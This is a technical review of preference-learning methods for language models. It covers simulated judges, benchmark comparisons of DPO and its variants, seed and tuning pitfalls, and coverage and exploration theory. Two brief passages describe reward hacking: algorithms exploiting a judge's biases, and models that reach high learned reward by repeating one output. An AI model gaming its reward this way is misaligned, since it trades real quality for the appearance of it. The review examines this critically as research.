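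In Zhao and Jun's synthetic experiment, uncertainty sampling, though a plausible rule, did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Of the 100 artificial comparisons, 40 had small differences in reward and provided information about almost the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these 40 and learned little about the other features, so it left many of the easy comparisons uncertain. Zhao and Jun measured success by the share of comparisons whose winner they could determine from the estimate, which puts particular weight on covering all the features.

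Zhao and Jun recommend labelling pairs of responses that are close in quality, whereas Melikidze and colleagues recommend pairs that are far apart. The two recommendations don't conflict, because the labels serve different purposes. Labels on close pairs help a reward model rank responses correctly, while pairs with a large difference in quality give DPO a reliable example to move towards and a poor one to move away from. Zhao and Jun didn't train a policy, so their results don't show how much a more accurate reward model would improve one.

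### When the judge shares the theory's assumptions

When a simulated judge draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, the algorithms' main assumption is guaranteed to hold. The experiments by Asghari and colleagues and the sentiment experiment by Ye and colleagues therefore test how well an algorithm learns when this assumption is true. They can't show whether the same improvements would appear with human judges.

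Asghari and colleagues defend their judge by arguing that a Gemini 1.5 Pro model is far larger than the Gemma models in the experiment, so its choices should be more complex than a Gemma model can represent, as human choices may be. This reasonably answers the concern that the learned reward model could copy the judge exactly. It doesn't address the concern that people may not have fixed scores at all.

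Active selection makes the difference between people and simulated judges more important. An exploring algorithm selects unusual pairs, which people might find harder to judge, or judge less consistently, than random ones. The simulated judge's error rate depends only on the size of the score difference, whether or not the pair is unusual. If human labels on the selected pairs were much noisier, each label would provide less information and the tenfold saving would shrink.

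Using the same judge to supply the labels and grade the result creates another problem. A simulated judge is itself a reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons, so it makes errors, and those errors count as true quality in the experiment. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, an algorithm that discovers this quickly gets a higher win rate and appears to need fewer labels. These measurements therefore don't show whether an algorithm is faster at learning what people want or at exploiting the judge's errors.

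Grading with a different judge helps to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues used both the training judge and a different one to test DEPO, their data-dependent exploration bonus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and compared DEPO with iterative DPO, XPO and Chen and colleagues' POPO. The first two result columns use the judge that supplied the training labels, and the third uses AlpacaEval 2 with its own judge. The last column comes from a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, where the program that passed more tests won the comparison.

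| Method | Win rate on training-like prompts, same judge | Win rate on general prompts, same judge | AlpacaEval 2, different judge | Easy coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1% | 57.6% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 58.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6% | 62.5% |

DEPO led plain iterative DPO by only 1.6 points in each setting with the training judge, but by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, so its advantage doesn't come only from fitting the training judge's errors. Zhang and colleagues also found that the pairs DEPO collected covered more directions in the feature space, as the bonus is meant to ensure.

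DEPO's gain over iterative DPO depended on the weight of its exploration bonus. On training-like prompts, DEPO's win rate was 74.1% at the default weight, 72.4% at twice that weight and 72.2% at a tenth of it. The two lower rates are slightly below iterative DPO's, so a poorly chosen weight can eliminate the advantage of an exploration bonus. Choosing the weight also requires additional training runs.

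The coding experiment does not rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption or a fallible judge, because the program that passes more tests always wins. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, compared with 57.6% for iterative DPO and 56.1% for the model before preference training. On the hard problems, DEPO solved 9.7%, iterative DPO 8.7% and the original model 6.9%. The exploration bonus therefore helped even without random labels from a score-based judge. However, it added only one percentage point on the hard problems, where good responses are rare and the benefit should in theory be clearest.

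## Head-to-head comparisons with equal data and tuning

DEPO's advantage over iterative DPO disappeared when its bonus weight was badly chosen, so a comparison of two algorithms partly measures how well each was tuned. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice in which researchers search over many settings for their new method, then compare its best result with a baseline at fixed settings. Controlled studies try to remove the new method's tuning advantage by giving every algorithm the same starting model, the same data and a similar search over settings.

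*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of DPO with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning optimiser for RLHF. The study trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each algorithm on five preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO had a higher average score on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and its overall lead was 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Both algorithms had the same preference data, but PPO used more computing because it also generates new responses during training.

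The choice of data mattered much more. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Much of that range comes from safety scores, which fell sharply after training on public votes from Chatbot Arena. Even so, a team that changed its algorithm and dataset at the same time could easily mistake the dataset's effect for the algorithm's.

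### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight direct alignment algorithms in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. In each setting, they started every run from the same instruction-tuned model and used the same preference pairs. For each algorithm, they searched over at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates.

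The eight algorithms differ in how they score a response and in how the loss uses the scores. DPO and IPO use the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy. SimPO and ORPO need no reference policy. Both start from p, the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which removes most of the effect of length. SimPO's score is log p, and ORPO's is the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ). A fifth algorithm, ASFT, has the same score as ORPO but a different loss:

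```
SimPO loss  =  −log σ( β log p_w − β log p_l − γ )
ORPO loss   =  −log σ( β s_w − β s_l )
ASFT loss   =  −log σ( β s_w )  −  log σ( −β s_l ),     where s = log( p / (1 − p) )
```

SimPO's γ is a margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected response's. The losses of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend only on the difference between the two scores, and Gorbatovski and colleagues call them pairwise. ASFT's loss is pointwise, meaning that one term raises the preferred response's score and another lowers the rejected response's, however far apart the two scores already are. The other pointwise algorithms are APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO's loss also contains a difference term, but at its best settings the pointwise terms are far larger.

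The next table shows each algorithm at its best settings. GPT-4o judged 500 Reddit summaries against reference summaries. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks judged by a model, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Algorithm | Loss | Reddit summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 2.6% |
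| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% |

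The summarisation results barely distinguish the algorithms, since all except ASFT score within 2.4 points of each other, with a standard error of about 1.3 points on each score. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, every pairwise algorithm beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks, but the pairwise algorithms differ little from each other.

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this split with a permutation test. Eight algorithms can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If the type of loss made no difference, each division would be equally likely to show the largest gap, so the actual division would show it with probability 1/70, or 0.014. The 8B models reached this value, the smallest the test can give, on all four measures: Arena-Hard, two versions of the AlpacaEval win rate, and MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. But all four measures come from the same eight trained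 models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, the test gave 0.014 on two measures, 0.057 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate, and 0.443 on MT-Bench. The average gap on the length-corrected win rate was 0.5 points, compared with 5.1 points with the 8-billion-parameter model.

With Mistral 7B, every pairwise algorithm again beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The pairwise algorithms also did better when Qwen 2.5 14B was trained on mathematics and evaluated without a model judge. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 31.5% to 32.8% with the pairwise algorithms and 30.8% to 31.0% with the pointwise ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the two ranges overlapped.

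The cleanest comparisons change only the form of the loss. ORPO's pairwise loss and ASFT's pointwise loss use the same score, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two other published scores in both forms. On mathematics with the 14B model, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points with one score and 0.9 points with the other.

Tuning was not perfectly equal, but this can't easily explain the result. At 8B, the planned searches covered 7 to 24 combinations of settings for each pairwise algorithm and 24 to 36 for each pointwise one, so the pointwise algorithms lost despite the larger searches. A more serious concern is that some searches may have been too narrow. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate on the grid, and three of the four pointwise algorithms did best at the lowest. A wider search might have improved any of these five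 algorithms.

### How unequal tuning creates winners

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which is the same as fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added it so they could tune all eight algorithms in the same way. The table shows the effect. Its figures for β = 1 are the final scores minus the reported gains.

| Algorithm and test | β = 1 | β tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 24.8% | 28.3% |
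| ASFT, AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| ORPO, Reddit summaries, 3B | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| ASFT, Reddit summaries, 3B | 43.8% | 87.2% |

Tuning β can change how two algorithms compare without any new theoretical idea. On AlpacaEval 2, tuned DPO scores 26.8%, which beats ORPO at β = 1 by 2 points but trails tuned ORPO by 1.4. On summaries, tuning ASFT's β reduces APO-Zero's lead over it from 49 points to 5.

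The surrounding procedure can matter even more than β. The published forms of ORPO and ASFT combine instruction fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage. In another experiment with the 8B model, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in this form and 24.1% when preference learning followed a separate fine-tuning stage. DPO, which always had that separate stage, scored 23.4%, so adding the stage moved ORPO from 8.6 points behind DPO to 0.7 points ahead.

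Testing more settings also tends to raise the best score by chance. Suppose 24 settings are equally good, but their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of the 24 will score about 1.6 points above their true average, while a baseline tested at one setting gets no such advantage. Retesting the winning setting on new prompts would remove this bias, but Gorbatovski and colleagues selected settings and reported scores on the same benchmark. As a partial check, they averaged each algorithm's three best settings. At 8B, the lowest pairwise average was 25.7% and the highest pointwise average was 22.8%, so the gap between the two groups doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

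Two algorithms with equal best scores may still differ in how hard those scores are to reach. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. They trained on one safety and helpfulness dataset, tested on another, and used a reward model to compare the responses. At their best settings the algorithms were close, with DPO's response beating SimPO's on 47.5% of prompts. When the researchers instead compared each algorithm's 75th-percentile run, which was better than three quarters of the settings tried, DPO won on only 44.3%. The case for SimPO is therefore stronger when a team can try only a few settings.

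### Why comparing the two responses might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses to prompt bias, their term for the average score a model gives to all the responses to one prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one 2. With β = 1, ORPO's pairwise loss is 0.31. Lowering both scores by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, leaves it at 0.31 because the difference between them is the same. ASFT's pointwise loss falls from 2.18 to 0.95, although the ranking hasn't changed. A pointwise loss therefore rewards the model for shifting both scores together.

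According to this hypothesis, these shifts take up capacity that the model could have used to rank difficult pairs. A model with ample capacity for its task can do both, so the type of loss makes little difference. If the task is very hard for the model, it does poorly with either loss. The gap between the losses should therefore be widest when the task is moderately hard for the model.

To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues built an artificial problem in which each prompt is a random number and each of its two responses has a random quality. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to both responses' scores, creating prompt bias without changing which response is better. They then trained small networks with one to eight hidden units to rank the responses, using several pairwise and pointwise losses, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

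Without the added bias, all the losses led to the same accuracy. With the bias, the results overlapped for networks with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better with three units, and the gap disappeared with more than four. Networks trained with pointwise losses also removed more of the prompt bias than those trained with pairwise losses, as the hypothesis predicts. In the real 8B models, scores also had more prompt bias after pairwise training, but the 3B results were mixed.

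This is good evidence that the mechanism can occur, but weaker evidence that it explains the benchmark results. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the 3B model's chat training as hard, its summarisation training as easy and the 8B model's chat training as intermediate, but they don't measure difficulty separately from the gap they want to explain. A stronger test would be to train a much larger model on the same chat data. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should narrow again.

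The result is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A pairwise loss fits only that difference, while a pointwise loss also fits the overall level of the scores, which the labels can't determine.

### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares more algorithms but doesn't tune them. All of them run in one codebase on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, with published default settings and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The study took about 235 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. The models generated the preference pairs, without human choices, from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The main test is the share of 1,319 new problems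 that a model answers correctly.

The largest experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so using several should show how much the result depends on those choices. DPO solved 49.76% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. Eleven variants had a higher average, led by ORPO with 53.89% and a standard deviation of 0.60 points. SimPO had the lowest average, at 38.23%.

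Li tested each variant against DPO. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62% even if all the algorithms are equal. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests and gives a threshold of 0.0026. For ORPO, the calculation is

```
standard error  =  √( 0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5 )      ≈  1.05 points
t               =  ( 53.89 − 49.76 ) / 1.05    ≈  3.9,   which gives p ≈ 0.013
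```

This is above the threshold, and none of the other 18 variants was significantly better than DPO either, while SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss have negligible benefits of about one percentage point, and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. With these standard deviations, a variant would have to lead by about 6.2 points (t ≈ 5.9) to reach p = 0.0026. A variant whose scores vary as much as DPO's would need a true advantage of about 7.7 points to have an 80% chance of passing the test. If its true advantage were one point, the test would detect it less than 1% of the time. Li claims 80% power to detect a one-point gain, which is inconsistent with the standard deviations in the same study.

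After the correction for 19 tests, the interval for the difference between the methods runs from ORPO being about 2 points worse than DPO to about 10 points better. The finding of "no significant winner" therefore doesn't show that the two are equal, and ORPO may still be better. Most of the uncertainty comes from the DPO runs, which take about 20 minutes each on one GPU. Fifteen more DPO runs, or five GPU-hours, would have cut the lead ORPO needed for significance to about 2 points, assuming the spread stayed the same.

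The averages also vary more than they would if the algorithms were equally good. Excluding SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, the other 18 averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with the roughly 1.1 points expected from the reported spread between runs. The choice of loss therefore seems to make a difference, even though the test can't identify a variant that beats DPO. However, this inference requires the five runs of each algorithm to be independent, which is in doubt.

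### A fault in the seeds

After the experiments, Li found that the training program had not passed the seed to the component that orders the examples. Every run of the same offline algorithm therefore processed the examples in the same order. In the main comparison at 1.5B, for instance, all three DPO runs scored 51.18%. The reinforcement learning runs did vary.

Li corrected the fault and retrained the five main offline algorithms at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell from 51.18% to 49.08% and SimPO's from 43.44% to 38.67%, but the ranking of the five didn't change. At 3B, the corrected results cover one or two runs per algorithm. The study reports no corrected runs for the sweep of 20 variants or for the 7B models.

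The effect on the sweep is hard to judge. For 12 of the 20 algorithms, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which suggests that the seeds changed nothing. Yet all 20 have a nonzero standard deviation in accuracy. The test doesn't sample answers at random, so identical models should solve identical problems. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear what the standard deviations in the sweep measure.

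In the corrected 1.5B runs, which are more reliable, IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. Three runs per loss is a small sample, but the 3-point gap doesn't support the claim that the choice of loss changes results by about one point.

### SimPO at two model sizes

In Li's study, SimPO was the worst of the main offline algorithms at 1.5B parameters and the best at 7B. Li marked answers under a strict rule, which requires a set format, and a flexible rule, which accepts other formats. Supervised fine-tuning in this table means training on the correct solutions, without preference pairs.

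| Algorithm | 1.5B, strict (corrected seeds) | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the flexible rule, DPO ranks first at 7B and SimPO fourth, so SimPO's win under the strict rule depends on the format of its answers, as Li partly acknowledges. Its 2-point lead over DPO under the strict rule is also only about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent. The seed fault affects these runs too, so each 7B figure effectively comes from one training run.

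The training method also varied with model size. Li trained the whole network in the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, which freezes the original network and trains small additional matrices. To separate the effect of method from that of size, Li tried both methods at 3B and found little difference. That check is weak because the 3B scores mainly reflect format. The untrained 3B model gets 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

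SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may have more to do with its settings than with its loss. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the loss favours a gap of at least γ/β = 5 in average log-probability. That gap makes a typical token of the preferred response about 148 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a larger Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, SimPO did best with β = 20 and a ratio γ/β of 0.8. Ahrabian and colleagues searched values of β from 1 to 2.5, a range they took from earlier work. Li's unusual settings aren't always harmful, since they did well at 7B under the strict rule, but an untuned comparison can't separate the effect of SimPO's loss from the effect of its settings.

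A broader result from the study looks more secure. The main algorithms at 1.5B differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, and by 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning. A large lead on problems like those in training may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks.

### Seventeen algorithms and 3,500 runs

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, including direct methods, classic reinforcement learning, and methods that generate several responses and learn from the best. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in more than 3,500 runs. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings.

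A 7B judge compared responses from each algorithm's best model with those from the starting model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates. REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. GRPO scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
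| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of about 3 points. The judge agrees with the correct label about 70% of the time, so if its errors are random, each measured gap is 40% of the true gap. The study can therefore distinguish DPO from deep Q-networks, but not from GRPO. The drop in IPO's win rate from 69% to 51% is too large to be sampling noise alone, and it shows how much a ranking can depend on the task.

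Spangher and colleagues' ranking of PPO doesn't necessarily contradict Ivison and colleagues, who found PPO slightly better than DPO, because the two studies don't test the same claim. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, while Ivison and colleagues ran it offline. The models, benchmarks and PPO settings also differ.

Some algorithms trained models that reached a high learned reward without writing good responses. Spangher and colleagues describe models that repeat the same output. In one example, the summary is a single word fragment written dozens of times. They therefore warn against ranking algorithms by reward alone.

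### Whether benchmark scores test the theorems

Benchmark scores such as win rates differ from the objectives in the theorems about DPO and IPO. Tuning also picks a different β, and so a different objective, for each algorithm. An algorithm could reach the optimum of its own objective and still lose the comparison because that optimum produces worse chat responses.

The tuned values of β also remove much of the difference between the losses. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B experiments, IPO did best with β = 0.001, which sets the target difference between the two log-ratios at 1/(2β) = 500. DPO did best with β = 0.003, at which predicting a preference with 98% confidence requires a difference of about 1,300. One pass through the data takes fewer than 500 training steps, so neither policy is likely to come near these values.

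Far from its optimum, each loss pushes the log-ratios of nearly every pair apart with almost constant strength. At a difference of 100, DPO's push is about 15% weaker than at the start of training, and IPO's is 20% weaker. The fixed target that distinguishes IPO in theory therefore has little influence, so it is unsurprising that the two algorithms score similarly. These scores are not evidence for or against the theorem about where IPO converges.

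Supporters of benchmark comparisons can reply that a useful guarantee should improve results in practice. Researchers present these proofs as reasons to adopt an algorithm, and a developer has little use for an advantage that disappears after ordinary tuning. This is a fair objection to claims of practical superiority. For example, DPO scores responses with a log-ratio derived from the RLHF objective. ORPO's log-odds score has no such derivation, yet after tuning ORPO does about as well at 8B parameters. The derivation may still explain why DPO works.

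The reply is weaker when an experiment lacks the conditions under which a theorem predicts a benefit. IPO should help most when labels are nearly unanimous, as they would be if a correct solution always beat a wrong one. Li's mathematics pairs are closer to this condition than ordinary chat data, and the results on them are mixed. IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points at 1.5B with corrected seeds, but lost by 2.5 points at 7B with effectively one run each. A direct test would vary only the share of unanimous labels and track the log-ratios during training.

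The three broadest comparisons, by Gorbatovski et al., Li, and Spangher et al., also include no results for χPO, XPO or COMAL. These algorithms have guarantees about poor coverage, exploration and cyclic preferences, where plain DPO has known weaknesses. The comparisons don't test those guarantees, so the finding that most losses perform alike applies mainly to DPO variants on well-behaved data.

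## The size of the response space and the gain from fresh samples

A language model can write so many different responses to a prompt that no algorithm can examine them all. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, as Zeng and colleagues note, so the number of possible 100-token responses is

```
128,000^100  ≈  10^511
```

Most of these are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to search. If only two tokens made sense at each position, there would be about 10³⁰ responses, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

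Many bandit proofs nevertheless require such a search in every round. An optimistic learner must find the response with the highest sum of estimated score and bonus, and a learner that chooses comparisons for informative labels must find the most uncertain pair. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that earlier exploration algorithms for language models either enumerate every response or minimise a training objective for which no efficient method is known. XPO is in the second group. Other work on linear bandits assumes an oracle, a subroutine that returns the highest-scoring option, but a language model only provides samples.

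### Sampling in place of searching

Practical programs therefore have the model write a number of candidates and choose among those, as Asghari and colleagues did with 16 per prompt. Let p be the probability that a single sample is good enough. This is the combined probability of all the good responses, since any particular long response is extremely unlikely. The chance that N samples include at least one good response is

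```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

| Probability of a good response, p | N = 16 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

If each sample has a probability p = 0.001 of being a good response, the model needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of producing at least one. An exploration bonus can change which candidate the algorithm picks, but the algorithm can only pick from responses the model has generated.

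Training changes p. A slightly better response may share features with a much better one, so learning from the first can make the second more likely. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a few unfavourable labels can lead the policy to stop producing a kind of response that includes some very good ones. To prevent this, their algorithm, DEPO, gives unfamiliar responses a larger bonus. In theory, the bonus is an average over responses that the updated policy would write. To save time, the program computes it only on pairs it has already collected, so it doesn't search for new responses either.

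### Why offline training needs better coverage

The coverage coefficient measures the same difficulty for a policy. Suppose the good responses have a combined probability of 0.001 under the reference policy. A policy that gives only these responses, in the same proportions as the reference, makes each of them 1,000 times as likely, so its coefficient is 1,000. No policy that always gives a good response has a lower coefficient. The coefficient is therefore roughly the number of reference samples needed to see one response of the kind the policy would give.

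*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities instead of the average. It defines global coverage, which limits this ratio for every policy, and local coverage, which limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. Global coverage is extremely demanding because, with 10⁵¹¹ possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵¹¹ or less, and a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of at least 10⁵¹¹. The limit can be lower only if the network can't represent such policies.

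Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, and that RLHF has a guarantee under local coverage. Leaving out constants, the guarantees are

```
DPO:   shortfall  ≤  C_global × √(error of the implied reward)
RLHF:  shortfall  ≤  C_local  × √(error of the reward model)
```

Both errors are mean squared errors on responses from the reference policy. The coefficients differ because RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the trained policy. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R/β. DPO's loss uses only the log-ratios of responses in the dataset, so it doesn't measure how much probability moves to responses outside it.

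Their proof uses a version of the three-response problem in which rewards are finite and DPO has learned them almost perfectly. The reference policy gives only responses 1 and 2. Suppose the trained policy's implied rewards for both are 0.01 too low. The difference between them is still right, so DPO's loss is as low as it can be. But at β = 0.1 the two responses have a combined probability of exp(−0.1), or 90.5%. The remaining 9.5% goes to response 3, which makes the KL divergence infinite because the reference never gives that response. Gopalan and colleagues object that the example only shows that such a policy exists, and that it's unclear whether DPO training would ever produce one.

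The guarantee for RLHF also has a weakness, because the local coefficient can be very large, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, even RLHF's exact optimum can make a response up to 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference model. The theorems give a reason to expect online training to be safer, but the bounds are too loose to predict how much better it will be.

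To test the explanation, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which adds an online KL penalty to DPO. HyPO samples responses from the policy during training but uses them only to measure how far the policy has moved, so they need no labels. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three training runs.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL divergence | HyPO's KL divergence |
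|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The improvement at 2.8B is several times the standard error of the runs, while the one at 1.4B is only about twice. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO scored 30.7% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 28.4%. These results support the view that missing regularisation is part of DPO's problem, but it isn't the whole problem, because HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's did in earlier work with the same setup. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward model may generalise better than the policy.

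### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues (2024), among others, have studied it. Gopalan and colleagues describe this work as showing that a single training step on the DPO loss can make a preferred response less likely than it was under the starting model. The lost probability has to go to other responses, almost none of which are in the dataset.

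Song and colleagues argue that displacement can be a good sign. If the best response is missing from the data, a policy can only give it more often by giving other responses less often, and those may include the preferred ones. Their example has three responses, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of two features. The dataset only compares responses 1 and 2, the reference policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time, and β is 1. As printed, the weights make either response 1 or response 2 the best, so the table swaps the two weights.

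| Response | Features | Reward | Reference probability | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 2 | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 33% | 1.1% |
| 3, never compared | (0, 1) | 10 | 33% | 98.9% |

Response 2 beats response 1 in almost every comparison, but training lowers its probability from 33% to 1.1%. The labels show that more of the second feature and less of the first is better, and response 3 goes further in that direction. The resulting policy is correct if rewards are linear in the features, but training on the same pairs would produce the same policy even if response 3 were terrible.

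Song and colleagues also simulated a problem with 100 responses and 16 features, in which the 10,000 training pairs covered only half of the responses. Under both DPO and an online method, the preferred responses became less likely on average, and the best response, which was not in the data, became more likely. They then removed the features, so learning about one response gave no information about another. With 500 responses, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data regardless of their quality.

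That last result depends on the details of training. Plain gradient descent on a policy with one logit per response, all equal at the start, can't make responses outside the data more likely, so the simulation must have differed from this case, perhaps in its optimiser.

A fall in the preferred responses' probability therefore does not prove that training has gone wrong. One also has to sample from the trained model and see what it writes instead. Liu and colleagues' imitation loss counteracts displacement whether or not the displacement is harmful, so in the three-response example it would hold the policy back from the best response. Online training can distinguish harmful displacement from harmless displacement if the judge or reward model scores the new responses correctly.

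### How the starting model limits exploration

Online training can still fail to find a good response if the starting model almost never writes one. Foster and colleagues count the labels an algorithm needs separately from the samples. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the reference's. Plain online DPO labels every pair it samples, so in difficult cases it needs about C labels, up to a limit of exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. With d features, XPO's guarantee requires only about d²/ε² labels for a shortfall of ε, regardless of C.

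Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost in samples in the same way. Their proof hides one good response among Y possible ones, and the learner can only obtain responses by sampling from the reference policy or from other policies in its class. Unless it labels at least Y/8 responses, the number of samples it needs is at least a constant times

```
the smallest of   exp(β²d / 2),   exp(1 / (2β))   and   C
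```

The learner can either sample from the reference policy until the hidden response appears, which takes about C samples, or search for settings of the policy's d parameters that make the response common, which takes time exponential in d.

At β = 0.1, the middle term is about 148, so the theorem allows a fairly short search. The term rises to about 22,000 at β = 0.05 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01. The first term is smaller than the middle term unless d is at least 1,000, 8,000 and 1 million respectively. The bound is weak at β = 0.1 because the KL penalty makes very rare responses less worth finding. With rewards in a range of 1, the optimal policy at this β can make a response at most about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference. A response that starts at one in a billion would therefore remain very rare even if the algorithm found it. The starting model matters most when developers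 allow the policy to move far from it.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of samples proportional to C. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and collects feedback on a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features is unlike those of earlier pairs. Drawing more samples takes more computing time but few extra labels. The algorithm then fits a reward to the feedback and uses that reward to filter samples from the reference policy, keeping each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. The filter doesn't use the estimate when there is too little feedback to estimate a response's reward reliably.

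The saving in labels requires a great deal of computing. With 20 features, a reward range of 1, and β and ε both 0.1, the guarantee allows for 40,000 labels and, if C is 1,000, 160 trillion samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. But the finished policy also filters samples, so it needs about C samples from the reference for every answer it gives to a user.

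Another of their theorems shows that algorithms can't in general combine few labels with a running time polynomial in C and the other quantities if they explore only by changing the training objective, as XPO does, and then sample from the resulting policies. All these results concern the hardest problems in which policies reweight the reference using a weighted sum of features. They don't rule out XPO working well on ordinary prompts, but they show that its guarantee about labels doesn't cover running time, which could be enormous.

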